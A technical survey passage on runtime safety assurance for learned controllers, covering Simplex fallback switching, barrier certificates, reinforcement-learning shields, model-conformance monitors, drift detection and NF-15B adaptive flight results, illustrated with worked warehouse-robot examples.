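The Simplex architecture was originally a way to upgrade control systems safely while they operate (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*). Besides the fallback controller, it has a switching rule and an unverified controller, which normally runs the machine and may be a neural network or a program that keeps learning. The rule hands control to the fallback whenever the machine is about to leave the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

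Suppose a learned controller drives the warehouse robot at up to v = 2 m/s, and the fallback brakes in a straight line at b = 2 m/s². The monitor measures the clearance ahead every 0.1 s, and the brakes take another 0.1 s to respond. At top speed, the robot travels 0.4 m during this 0.2 s delay and another v²/(2b) = 1 m while braking, so it needs 1.4 m to stop. The engineers set the monitor to switch to the fallback at a clearance of 1.5 m.

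The proof goes from one check to the next. If the clearance at a check is at least 1.5 m, the learned controller keeps control. Whatever it does, the robot can move at most 0.2 m before the next check, so the clearance will then be at least 1.3 m. If the clearance at that check is below 1.5 m, the fallback takes over and needs only 1.2 m, which covers 0.2 m before the brakes respond and 1 m to stop. Otherwise, the same argument applies to the following check. The robot therefore never hits a stationary obstacle.

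The proof uses only one fact about the learned controller, its speed limit of 2 m/s. It therefore still holds if the controller retrains every night, malfunctions or drives straight at the shelf, as long as the controller cannot exceed that limit, alter the monitor or override the brakes.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule of this kind for unmanned aircraft and checked it with PVS, a program that verifies proofs. The rule has three conditions:

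1. The machine starts in a safe state, and either the unverified controller is allowed to run or the fallback can take over.
2. From any safe state, the machine stays safe until the next check whatever the unverified controller does, and at that check either the controller is allowed to continue or the fallback can take over.
3. From any state in which the fallback can take over, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

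In one of their examples, the second condition assumes only that the unverified controller has a maximum speed. The third concerns only the fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many designs assume the fallback and switching rule are correct, and that the architecture loses all its safety guarantees if these are not verified.

Suppose the floor gets wet and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². The robot now needs 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 m to stop. If the fallback takes over at 1.5 m, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. Switching at 1.5 m is safe only while the brakes deliver at least 1.82 m/s². The monitor, the switch and the fallback all work as designed, but the recoverable set has shrunk and the switching rule still uses the old one.

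Engineers could set the switch at 2.4 m, but then the robot would brake too early on every dry day. Maderbacher and colleagues try to reduce such interventions by enlarging the recoverable set during operation. When the unverified controller proposes a command that would leave the known set, the fallback takes over. A program then tries to prove that the fallback could also have recovered from the state the command would have reached. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state, and all states reachable from it under the fallback, to the set, so the same command will not trigger a switch next time. If the proof fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set. These proofs use the original model of the machine, so on a wet floor they could enlarge a set that is already too large.

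### How much model error a fallback can absorb

A fallback that steers has to return the machine to a safe path as well as slow it down. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, give a condition that states how wrong the model may be. They surround the safe path with a tube of radius r, measured in a suitable distance. Inside the tube, the fallback shrinks the distance to the path at a rate γ. If disturbances and model errors together push the machine away at a speed of at most d, the machine stays in the tube provided that

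d ≤ γr,

and its distance from the path eventually falls to d/γ or less. For example, a tube of radius 2 m and a rate of 0.5 per second tolerate errors of up to 1 m/s. An error of 0.6 m/s would leave the machine within 1.2 m of the path.

Many other safety methods require an accurate model of the machine's normal operation. Berrueta and colleagues object that the most valuable manoeuvres happen at the limits of grip, where models are least reliable. With their method, only the fallback needs a certified model. Scheduling the handover in advance still depends on predicting where the unverified controller will take the machine, so a prediction error can make the handover late. They also used the method on a full-scale racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line.

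### How often the monitor must check

Switching at 1.5 m leaves 0.1 m to spare, which the robot covers in 0.05 s. Suppose a software update, perhaps one that changes no safety code, gives the robot's computer more work, so the monitor checks every 0.2 s instead of every 0.1 s. The total delay rises to 0.3 s and the required distance to 1.6 m, so even on a dry floor the robot can hit an obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

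Slagel and colleagues show how the interval between checks affects a design. An unverified controller may fly an aircraft anywhere within a circle, and in the surrounding ring a fallback turns the aircraft back towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the largest turning radius. For an aircraft that flies at up to 20 m/s, has a turning radius of at most 50 m and is checked every half second, the ring must be at least 10 + 100 = 110 m wide.

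*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) treats whether the monitor checks often enough as something to prove. It divides a car's approach to a pedestrian crossing into four levels, called safer, safe, unsafe and bad. Each boundary between levels is set at a distance from the crossing equal to the car's stopping distance plus its speed times a time gap fixed for that boundary. If the gaps at the outer edge of "safe" and the inner edge of "unsafe" differ by 0.3 s, a car at any constant speed crosses both levels in 0.3 s. A monitor that checks every 0.4 s could miss both levels and next detect the car in the "bad" level.

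They also require that the fallback bring the car back to "safer" within a fixed time and without passing through "bad". This was hard to prove at low speeds, because all the boundaries meet when the car stops. They solved this by also counting a car as "safer" if it is very slow or far away. Their proofs cover a stated range of speeds and accelerations, so a change that makes the car accelerate faster requires new proofs.

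### Switching back

Once the fallback has made the machine safe, the unverified controller usually has to resume work. Slagel and colleagues add a fourth condition, which lets the controller resume only in states where the switching rule allows it to run. The safety proof then covers any number of switches in either direction.

They also have a rule for proving that the machine can return to such a state, and apply it to two aircraft flying towards each other. One moves sideways until they have passed, and then its original controller resumes. The rule proves only that at least one execution leads back to normal operation, not that every execution does.

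The robot could repeatedly stop in front of a pallet, return control to the learned controller and drive at the pallet again, never hitting it but never delivering anything. Engineers can prevent this rapid alternation by requiring more clearance to return control to the learned controller than to leave it in control, but the robot may then wait until a person moves the pallet. The safety proof holds whether the robot makes its deliveries or waits forever.

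### Barrier certificates

Computing a recoverable set exactly is often too hard. A barrier certificate is a function B of the machine's state that proves safety without listing every state the machine can reach. In the simplest version, B is at most 0 at the start, positive in every unsafe state, and never rises as the machine moves. The machine then cannot enter an unsafe state, because B would have to rise.

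If chance affects the machine, B need only meet the weaker conditions from the previous section, chiefly that it does not rise on average. Suppose we stop the clock if the machine ever becomes unsafe. The average value of B at that point cannot exceed its starting value B(x₀), and B is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore at least

1 − B(x₀).

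For example, suppose a robot drives along a shelf, and each second it moves 10 cm away from the shelf with probability 0.6 or 10 cm closer with probability 0.4. Let k be its distance from the shelf in steps of 10 cm, and let B = (2/3)ᵏ, which is 1 on contact. The average next value of B is 0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹, which equals (2/3)ᵏ, so B does not rise on average. If the robot starts 1 m from the shelf, k = 10 and B is about 0.017, so it stays clear of the shelf with probability at least 98.2%.

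If wear on the wheels lowers the probability of moving away from 0.6 to 0.55, B rises by about 4% per step on average, and the certificate becomes invalid. The probability of hitting the shelf is then 13%. If the probability of moving away falls to 0.5, the robot is certain to hit the shelf eventually. The statistical tests in the previous section can check for such a rise in B during operation.

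A certificate for a particular controller has to be checked again each time the controller learns something. Engineers can avoid this by certifying the fallback controller instead. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* proves the fallback safe with a barrier certificate and derives the switching rule from it by approximating how the certificate's value can change before the next check. The paper tests the method on simulated small power grids controlled by a neural network. The grids stayed safe during attacks on the neural network, even though the grid model was only approximate. On average, the switch happened only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The method protects against any neural network's behavior, but it needs a bound on the grid model's error and doesn't protect a grid that has changed by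 more than that bound.

### Shields for learning controllers

A Simplex monitor replaces one controller with another, while a shield leaves the learning controller in place but limits the actions it may choose at each step. Engineers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Without a shield, the program would also try dangerous actions.

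*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the shield a budget, which is the probability of a violation that the engineers accept over the whole run. For every state, the shield has an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the program acts as safely as possible from then on. This bound is a barrier certificate in discrete form. The shield allows an action only if the average budget needed afterwards does not exceed the remaining budget.

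Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action leads either to a state that needs 2% or to one that needs 6%. In ten samples, each outcome occurred five times, so the estimated average need is 4%, and a shield that uses this estimate allows the action. But with only ten samples, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of the worse state is 19% to 81%. At 81% the average is 5.2%, so a shield that uses the worst case in the interval blocks the action. After 100 samples with the same split, the upper limit falls to 60% and the worst-case average to 4.4%, so this second shield also allows the action.

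Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller that obeys the worst-case shield meets the safety requirement if the true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. Under further assumptions, they also prove that the shield allows every controller that is safe in the worst case. In their experiments with few samples, shields built on single estimates of the probabilities frequently missed the required safety level, while the worst-case shields met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three runs, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the experiments.

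With few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no shield meets the requirement, and the system cannot start. Many samples from before a change produce a narrow range around a value that is no longer true, as the log of 1,000 tries did, so the shield relies on a precise but wrong estimate. No number of samples can prove that an unobserved event is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that engineers know which events are possible or that they know a minimum probability for each possible event.

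A shield can adapt too. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds the shield as its model improves, with the first update after 1,000 training episodes. Until then, a shield with optimistic estimates treats almost all actions as safe, so it gives the least protection at the start of training, when the program has learned the least. The first update usually changes the shield a great deal. This affects the learning program like a change in the environment, and its reward drops until it adapts to the new limits.

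Other shields keep a backup controller and predict whether it could still recover the system after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes this prediction with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. The shield accepts the action if the predicted range of states stays safe at every step and reaches, within a fixed time, a region where the backup controller can keep the system. The guarantee requires the models' uncertainty estimates to be correct with a stated probability. After a change in the machine, a model trained on old data may make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

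*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) handles such changes with a shield that infers hidden properties of the machine from recent behaviour and uses conformal prediction to decide which actions are too uncertain. In simulation, the shield consistently led to fewer violations than other methods, but it did not eliminate them. The theory bounds the average rate of violations, under assumptions about how the system scores them.

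A shield can keep a controller safe but make it perform badly. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing shields commonly replace a blocked action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, without considering how well the machine will perform afterwards. A blocked robot might, for example, reverse into a dead end. Their shield simulates several safe continuations and prefers those with higher expected reward. On small grids, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. This improves performance without weakening safety, but a safety guarantee still does not ensure that the controller does its task well.

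### Checking that the machine still fits the model

All these proofs would be more useful if the machine could detect that its model had become false. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer that generates a monitor for this purpose from a proved model.

The model describes one cycle of the system, including the controller's decision and the physical motion that follows. Engineers first prove that the system stays safe over any number of cycles. ModelPlex then derives a formula that compares the states before and after a cycle, along with a proof that the formula is true only if the model permits that change. As long as every observed cycle satisfies the formula, the safety proof applies to what has happened so far.

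A Simplex monitor checks whether the controller's behaviour is still recoverable, while a ModelPlex monitor also checks whether the physical behaviour matches the model. For example, the robot's model might include a minimum speed reduction of 0.2 m/s in every 0.1 s of braking. On the wet floor, the speed falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s in the first 0.1 s, so the monitor reports a mismatch.

By then the robot, which began to brake with 1.1 m left, has only 0.9 m left and needs 1.8 m to stop. A monitor can check a controller's decision before it takes effect, but it can check the physical result only afterwards. Detecting the mismatch therefore helps only if it happens during an earlier, harmless stop, so that the robot can slow down or switch to the fallback at a greater distance.

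Sensors also limit what the monitor can conclude. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state the monitor cannot observe completely. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. After 0.1 s of braking, the measured drop in speed could be as small as 0.1 m/s on a dry floor and as large as 0.2 m/s on a wet one, so the monitor may not be able to tell a dry floor from a wet one. After 0.3 s, the measured drop is at least 0.5 m/s on a dry floor and at most 0.4 m/s on a wet one, so the readings are enough to distinguish the two with certainty.

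ModelPlex requires no information about how the controller works, so it can be used with any learned controller. But a passed check covers only the quantities in the model. If the model has no variable for a person who walks into the aisle, every cycle can pass the check until the person is hurt.

### When monitor and controller share an input

The Simplex proof for the robot assumes that the clearance measurement is correct. Suppose the learned controller and the monitor share a distance sensor, and dirt on the lens makes it read 0.3 m too long, so both overestimate the clearance. The monitor switches to the fallback when the sensor reads 1.5 m, but the true clearance is then only 1.2 m, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s on a dry floor.

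The same collision can happen even when every sensor works if the monitor calculates its switching distance from the robot's learned estimate of its braking deceleration. An estimate of 2.5 m/s² instead of the true 2 m/s² shortens the switching distance to 1.2 m. The monitor should therefore calculate the distance from a fixed, cautious deceleration value that the learning program cannot change.

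*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses shared inputs for self-driving cars. The car detects obstacles with a neural network and a simpler detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can state mathematically which obstacles the simpler detector must find, depending on their height and distance. If the network misses one of these, the simpler detector makes the car brake.

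Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how a fault can spread from one program to another. If an earlier program feeds the neural network but not the simple detector, a fault in that program cannot cause a collision by way of a missed obstacle. If it feeds both, one fault can disable both, and the probability of failure rises from zero to f₁f₃, where f₁ is the probability that a missed obstacle leads to a failure and f₃ is the probability that the fault spreads to the simple detector. They prove that this shared dependence breaks the guarantee whenever both probabilities are above zero.

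Bansal and colleagues allow the simple detector to use programs on separate branches of the graph, such as the network's lane detection. Knowing the lanes, the car doesn't have to brake for an obstacle in the next lane. The guarantee against a missed obstacle still holds if the lane detection is right. If the lane detection and the network's obstacle detection are both wrong, the risk is higher than it would be without sharing. For example, if the lane fault causes a failure with probability 0.5, the obstacle fault causes one with probability 0.9, and the lane fault misleads the simple detector with probability 0.5, then the probability of failure is 0.95 with no safety layer, 0.5 with a safety layer that doesn't use the lane detection, and 0.725 with one that does. They accept this because a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger.

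Their proof assumes that no sensor fails. The neural network in their design also uses the lidar, so both detectors depend on it, and only this assumption rules out the case that their theorem forbids. They leave sensor failures to other methods. A second sensor of a different type would remove this shared dependence, though rain or dust might still affect both sensors.

### When no fallback is safe

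Every fallback proof requires that the machine start in a recoverable state. For this, Bansal and colleagues assume that from every permitted state, the safety software can find at least one action that leads to another permitted state. Their safe action is braking, which requires working brakes and, in their proof, stationary obstacles.

Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s. The robot takes 1.2 s to stop and travels 1.4 m in that time, while the person covers 1.8 m, so it needs 3.2 m of clearance to stop before they meet. If it switches to the fallback when the person is 1.5 m away, it is still moving at about 1.5 m/s on contact. If the person steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead, no controller can stop the robot in time, however well the monitor works. The robot can only avoid this by driving more slowly wherever someone might step out. At 1 m/s, it travels 0.45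 m while stopping instead of 1.4 m.

An aircraft's fallback has to be another way of flying. In Slagel and colleagues' example with two aircraft, one of them moves sideways. If the aircraft must stay 10 m apart, fly at up to 10 m/s each, accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² and check every 0.1 s, the manoeuvre must start when they are 52 m apart. Slagel and colleagues suggest using this for package delivery between tall buildings, but their model contains only the two aircraft. If a wall stands less than 10 m to the side, the manoeuvre flies the aircraft into it, even though it was proved to keep the two aircraft apart.

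## Laboratory and simulation experiments with monitors under change

A safety proof covers only the situations in its model, but a machine in use also encounters others. Researchers can test a monitor in such situations by deliberately changing something, such as the sensors or the mix of data, and counting the violations it catches and the false alarms it raises.

### Unfamiliar conditions and dangerous ones

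A controller can work safely on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced motions quite unlike those in training, yet the network often kept the pole upright. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar input would have stopped a working controller.

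Their own monitor therefore predicts violations directly. A neural network reads a vehicle's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle, subtracts the required clearance, and raises an alarm if the remainder is smaller than an error margin. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin and widens it after misses. For example, if a car must keep 0.3 m from the walls and its closest predicted approach is 0.5 m, the remainder is 0.2 m, so a margin of 0.25 m triggers an alarm. The monitor also saves the episodes it predicted badly and trains an extra predictor on them. At each step, it uses the predictor whose training data best match the current motion.

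The first test used a simulated F1Tenth car, a small-scale racing car. A neural network steered it through a corridor 1.5 m wide using 21 laser distance readings, and Lin and colleagues then removed five of the readings. Without a margin, the monitor predicted 48% of the violations. The adaptive margin raised that share to 56%, no better than a fixed one. Adding the extra predictor raised it to 94%, and the average warning came 4.75 steps ahead instead of 3.1, out of a possible 5. But the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of very bad predictions in the test, which gave the extra predictor little to learn from.

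With strong noise added to the readings, the adaptive margin alone predicted 96% of the violations, but only 61% of its alarms were correct. The extra predictor raised that share to 79%. In a second test, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. The full method predicted 98% of the violations, and about 40% of its alarms were false.

The monitor received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so the missing and noisy readings affected only the controller. A monitor on a real car would not have exact positions and might depend on the same laser sensor as the controller.

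### Detecting harm with few labels or none

The car's monitor can check its prediction within five steps, but a prediction of whether a patient will die within 14 days takes much longer to check. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M for cases like the second. It compares a model with plausible variants of itself, without using labels, and creates the variants by making only the last layer of the neural network random.

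D3M checks new cases in small batches, such as 50 at a time. If the alarm threshold is the level that 90% of batches stayed below before deployment, about 10% of batches cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. D3M doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are patient records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to worsen predictions: heart-disease data from other hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday images, and tissue slides from other hospitals. With batches of 50, D3M detected the change in 69%, 74% and 99% of trials respectively. With batches of 10, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. Detectron, a rival method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring, detected the change in 82%, 83% and 96% of trials with batches of 50.

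D3M's detection rate for heart disease varied widely across ten repetitions of the experiment. With batches of 50, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points. With batches of 20, the average detection rate was 25%, lower than with batches of 10. A hospital that installs one copy of D3M therefore can't count on getting the average rate. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the method needs careful tuning, because one of its settings can push both the detection rate and the false alarm rate towards 100%.

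A few true labels allow a stronger guarantee, as in the prediction-powered risk monitoring of Zhang and colleagues, which corrects guessed labels with a small labelled sample. It raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the error before deployment plus a tolerance. How much the estimate relies on the guesses depends on a weight η, whose best value is

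η = Cov(true loss, guessed loss) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(guessed loss)),

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, and a loss is the model's error on one example, measured against the true or the guessed label. If the guesses are unrelated to the truth, η is 0 and the method uses only the true labels. In the experiments each step supplied 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled examples, so perfect guesses would give η = 15/16. The program estimates η from the last 60 steps.

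In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images a model had to classify. The model's average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled examples raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

In another experiment, a language model was given questions that it couldn't answer, starting at step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with guessed labels and 530 without. With adaptive weights, the average alarm came at step 509 when the weakest of five models guessed the labels and at step 450 when the strongest did. Even the earlier of these alarms came 250 steps after the questions changed, partly because the average error includes the 200 good steps before the change. The default settings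 also allow a 25% chance of a false alarm at some point, and lowering that chance would delay the alarms further.

### Stopping a faulty robot arm

An alarm prevents harm only if it triggers a response in time. Cao and colleagues connected their monitor to a robot arm controlled by a large neural network that took images and written instructions as input. The monitor bets against the hypothesis that a barrier certificate's value doesn't rise on average. The arm had three tasks, including opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate, and had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace.

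Cao and colleagues injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's motion commands by 90°, 137° or 180°. A fourth combined the 90° rotation with a dead zone in which small commands had no effect. The last two applied a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons to the hand. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without this stop and in 19 with it. In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, and the arm would otherwise have left at step 206. The monitor took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, so computing time didn't cause the misses. In most of the missed runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

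These figures come from the setting that lowers the alarm threshold early in a run, which here raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs, compared with 19 at the lower threshold. The lower threshold looks like the better choice for this arm, since it caused no alarms in runs without faults.

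### Guaranteed and measured rates

Three of these papers report a guaranteed rate alongside a measured one.

| Guarantee | Guaranteed | Measured | Did its assumptions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: false alarms per run, adaptive bets | At most 5% | 0.9% from the worst starting state | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues: false alarms per run, simplest bet (λ = 1/B) | At most 5% | 4.8% from the worst starting state | Yes |
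| Zhang and colleagues: chance of any false alarm, language-model test | At most 15% | Below 15% at every step | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues: errors within a fixed conformal margin, corridor car | At least 90% | 92% with no imposed change, 72% with strong noise | No |
| Lin and colleagues: the same, race car | At least 90% | 83% with no imposed change, 64% with five other cars | No |
| Lin and colleagues: errors within a "robust" conformal margin, both cars | At least 90% | 36% to 52% | No |

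The first two rows come from a simulated system for which Cao and colleagues could prove the certificate valid. They ran it 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. The 4.8% for the simplest bet is very close to the limit, so the guarantee has almost no slack in that case.

A correct alarm that a certificate is invalid can still be useless to an operator. In another system, Cao and colleagues added noise from step 100, which made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the system never left the safe region. In a third system, whose certificate was invalid from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced that to 23%.

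The conformal margins failed because the new errors didn't resemble the old ones. Lin and colleagues estimated the total variation distance between the two error distributions, which limits how far coverage can fall. For the race car with five others on the track, the distance was 0.45, so a 90% margin should have covered at least about 45% of errors, and it covered 64%. Even with no imposed change, the distance was 0.14 for the corridor car and 0.16 for the race car.

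The "robust" margin allows for a shift up to a chosen distance. Lin and colleagues could set this distance to at most 0.08 for the corridor car and 0.03 for the race car, so even the unchanged conditions exceeded it. But the shift doesn't explain why the robust margin covered fewer errors than the ordinary one, because a margin that allows for shift should be wider given the same calibration data. Something else in the set-up probably contributed, so the result is weak evidence against the robust method.

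The adaptive margin stayed within its theoretical limits throughout, although these limits are very loose for short runs. With the step size Lin and colleagues used, average coverage over T steps is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 − 21/T. This bound is below zero for the first 23 steps and reaches 79.5% after 200, the maximum length of a run in the corridor. The averages also don't show where violations happen, and the measured rate of safe driving dropped suddenly when a car reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

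### When protection blocks recovery

A monitor that intervenes too early can stop a controller from adapting to a fault. Shojaei (2026) studied this in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, using a simulated spacecraft whose controller infers, while it operates, faults in the actuators that turn or push the craft. An actuator with a sign fault pushes in the opposite direction to its command, and one with a gain fault pushes too strongly or too weakly.

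Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of sign faults and 94.4% of gain faults. Neither a conventional controller that ignores faults nor a neural network trained from scratch to do the whole task recovered from any. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of gain faults.

A retrained version recovered from only 57–67% of faults outside the training range. Training on four times as much data from inside the range made the result worse, and Shojaei concludes that the variety of training faults matters more than the amount of data. A mission's engineers would therefore have to guess the range of possible faults before launch.

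A runtime shield with nine rules in temporal logic supervises the controller. A model checker proved that the shield's predictor is sound. However, Shojaei found that a shield that latches, meaning it puts the craft into a safe hold and keeps it there, can suppress a controller that would have recovered. With a sign fault, for example, the controller can discover that an actuator is reversed only after the craft has started to turn the wrong way, and that turn may itself break a rule.

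Shojaei's solution uses conformal prediction to set a deadline for the controller to recover. For example, if the 90% margin from recorded recoveries is 40 seconds, a shield that waits that long will interrupt at most 10% of future recoveries, provided the new faults resemble the recorded ones. With a deadline and a rule for engaging the shield that accounts for adaptation, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught the cases where the controller didn't recover.

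When recovery fails, the craft is out of control until the deadline passes. Outside the training range, that would happen in 33% to 43% of faults. The deadline is also less reliable there because it is based on recoveries of a different kind. Some systems don't have time to wait, such as a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s toward a shelf 1.5 m away, which has less than a second before it hits the shelf.

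In the robot arm trial by Cao and colleagues, stopping the arm at the alarm limited the damage while the system collected the data it needed to adapt. The stop hardly affected how often the arm finished its task, because the faults had already ruined most runs. The arm completed 12 of 180 tasks without the stop and 10 with it. Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the network's commands, after which the arm completed 101 tasks and left the workspace only once.

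### From equations to a physical robot

The proof for a Simplex design, which switches to a fallback controller when necessary, applies to equations of motion. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested such a design first on the equations, then in a detailed physics simulator and finally on a physical robot. The task was to follow a path, as a parcel-delivery robot would. With e as the distance from the path, φ as the heading error, v as the speed, ω as the turning rate and κ as the path's curvature, the equations are

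e′ = v sin φ and φ′ = ω − κv cos φ / (1 − κe).

The second equation contains the curvature, so a single recoverable set for all paths cannot be larger than the set for the worst bend. On a straight path, a robot using that set would switch to the fallback too early. Jäger and colleagues therefore divide the operating conditions into ranges and compute recoverable sets for each range in advance. During operation, a decision program uses these sets to construct one for the current conditions. It can also choose among several fallback controllers, such as the one that recovers fastest.

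The design kept the robot safe when Jäger and colleagues injected faults and when a neural network trained to imitate example driving was in control. However, the equations leave out wheel slip and motor delay. Jäger and colleagues used a physics simulator, which includes effects that the equations omit, to examine how far ahead the decision program has to predict under realistic conditions. Predicting further ahead makes the program switch earlier, which adds a safety margin. The size of that margin comes from a simulation, and a heavier load or a slipperier street than the simulated one might require a larger margin.

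The decision program took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which is less than 10% of the time between control decisions. The worst case is about 150 times the average, so the average alone is poor evidence that a monitor always finishes in time. The measured maximum is only the longest time seen in the tests, and other runs could take longer.

### Re-checking plans in time

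Checking a whole plan takes far longer than checking one step. Arya and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 seconds to re-check a stored plan written by a language model, and a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 5.4 m in that time. They avoided this delay during operation by checking the plan before each run, when the robot can wait.

Checking before every run suits slow changes, such as wheels wearing down over weeks, as long as someone updates the slip probability in the model. If the floor gets wet halfway through a run, the next check comes too late.

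Jäger and colleagues object to designs that compute new safety proofs on demand, because a small onboard computer may not finish before the next control decision. Their own design does the slow calculations in advance, but these cover only the conditions that engineers anticipated. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead presents a method for situations outside the conditions a system was designed for, which extends the probabilistic model and verifies the adapted behaviour during operation. Preliminary results show higher reliability. However, a system has little data about a situation it has only just encountered, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the extended model is.

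A formal check also covers only the property it tests. Shojaei's spacecraft uses a small language model to translate written orders into a formal planning language. A grammar restricts the model's output, which guarantees that every translation is well formed. But when the orders used unfamiliar phrasing, only 38% of the translations were exactly right, rising to 48% after training on more varied phrasing.

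### Changes that the experimenters chose

In nearly all these tests the experimenters knew what had changed, and some of them used that knowledge. Lin and colleagues chose the extra predictor's training time separately for missing and for noisy readings. Cao and colleagues tested the corrected arm on the same six faults that had produced the data for the correction, so its 101 completed tasks are little evidence of how it would handle other faults. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that another language model had failed to answer. This made the error rise sharply, and a smaller rise would have taken longer to detect.

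Natural drift can be less harmful than drift created for an experiment. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and tested it on records from each later half-year. Its predictions barely worsened, and the monitor D3M correctly raised few alarms. To produce harmful drift in the same records, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups to the test data. D3M and the other methods compared all detected that change.

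A simulation can't reveal a mechanism that nobody programmed into it. If Rohrs and colleagues had simulated only the single-lag plant that the designer assumed, the adaptive controller would have looked stable.

These experiments also do not measure how often harmful changes happen, which affects how far operators can trust an alarm. Suppose D3M checks a batch of 50 images every day, detects 74% of harmful changes, as it did in the image test, and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other days. If half the days have a harmful change, as in a balanced experiment, 88% of the alarms are correct. If only one day in a hundred has one, about 7% are correct.

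## Flight tests and operating records

In a flight test, as in a simulator, engineers choose the fault, but they don't control the weather, how the airframe bends or how the pilot responds. Once a system is in service, they don't choose the faults either, but its operating records can show how often problems occur if someone logs them.

### A fighter that adapted in the air

NASA's NF-15B is a modified F-15 fighter with two canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings. The canards follow the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the aircraft needs this movement to be stable in pitch. Engineers could reduce its stability in flight by multiplying the signal to the canards by a number below 1. A negative multiplier moves them in the opposite direction. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the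 aircraft was barely stable without adaptation at a multiplier of −1.75.

The basic controller compares the aircraft's response with a reference model and corrects the difference. A small neural network adds to the correction. Its output is a weighted sum of a few signals, such as the pitch error, the running total of that error and the angle of attack, so changing a weight amounts to changing a gain. The program adjusts the weights every 0.0125 seconds according to the remaining error. Engineers limited the size of each weight and gave the learning a dead zone, so that small errors do not change the weights. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw in simulations of the healthy aircraft flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres.

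Bosworth measured stability by phase margin, the additional lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the control loop can take before it becomes unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

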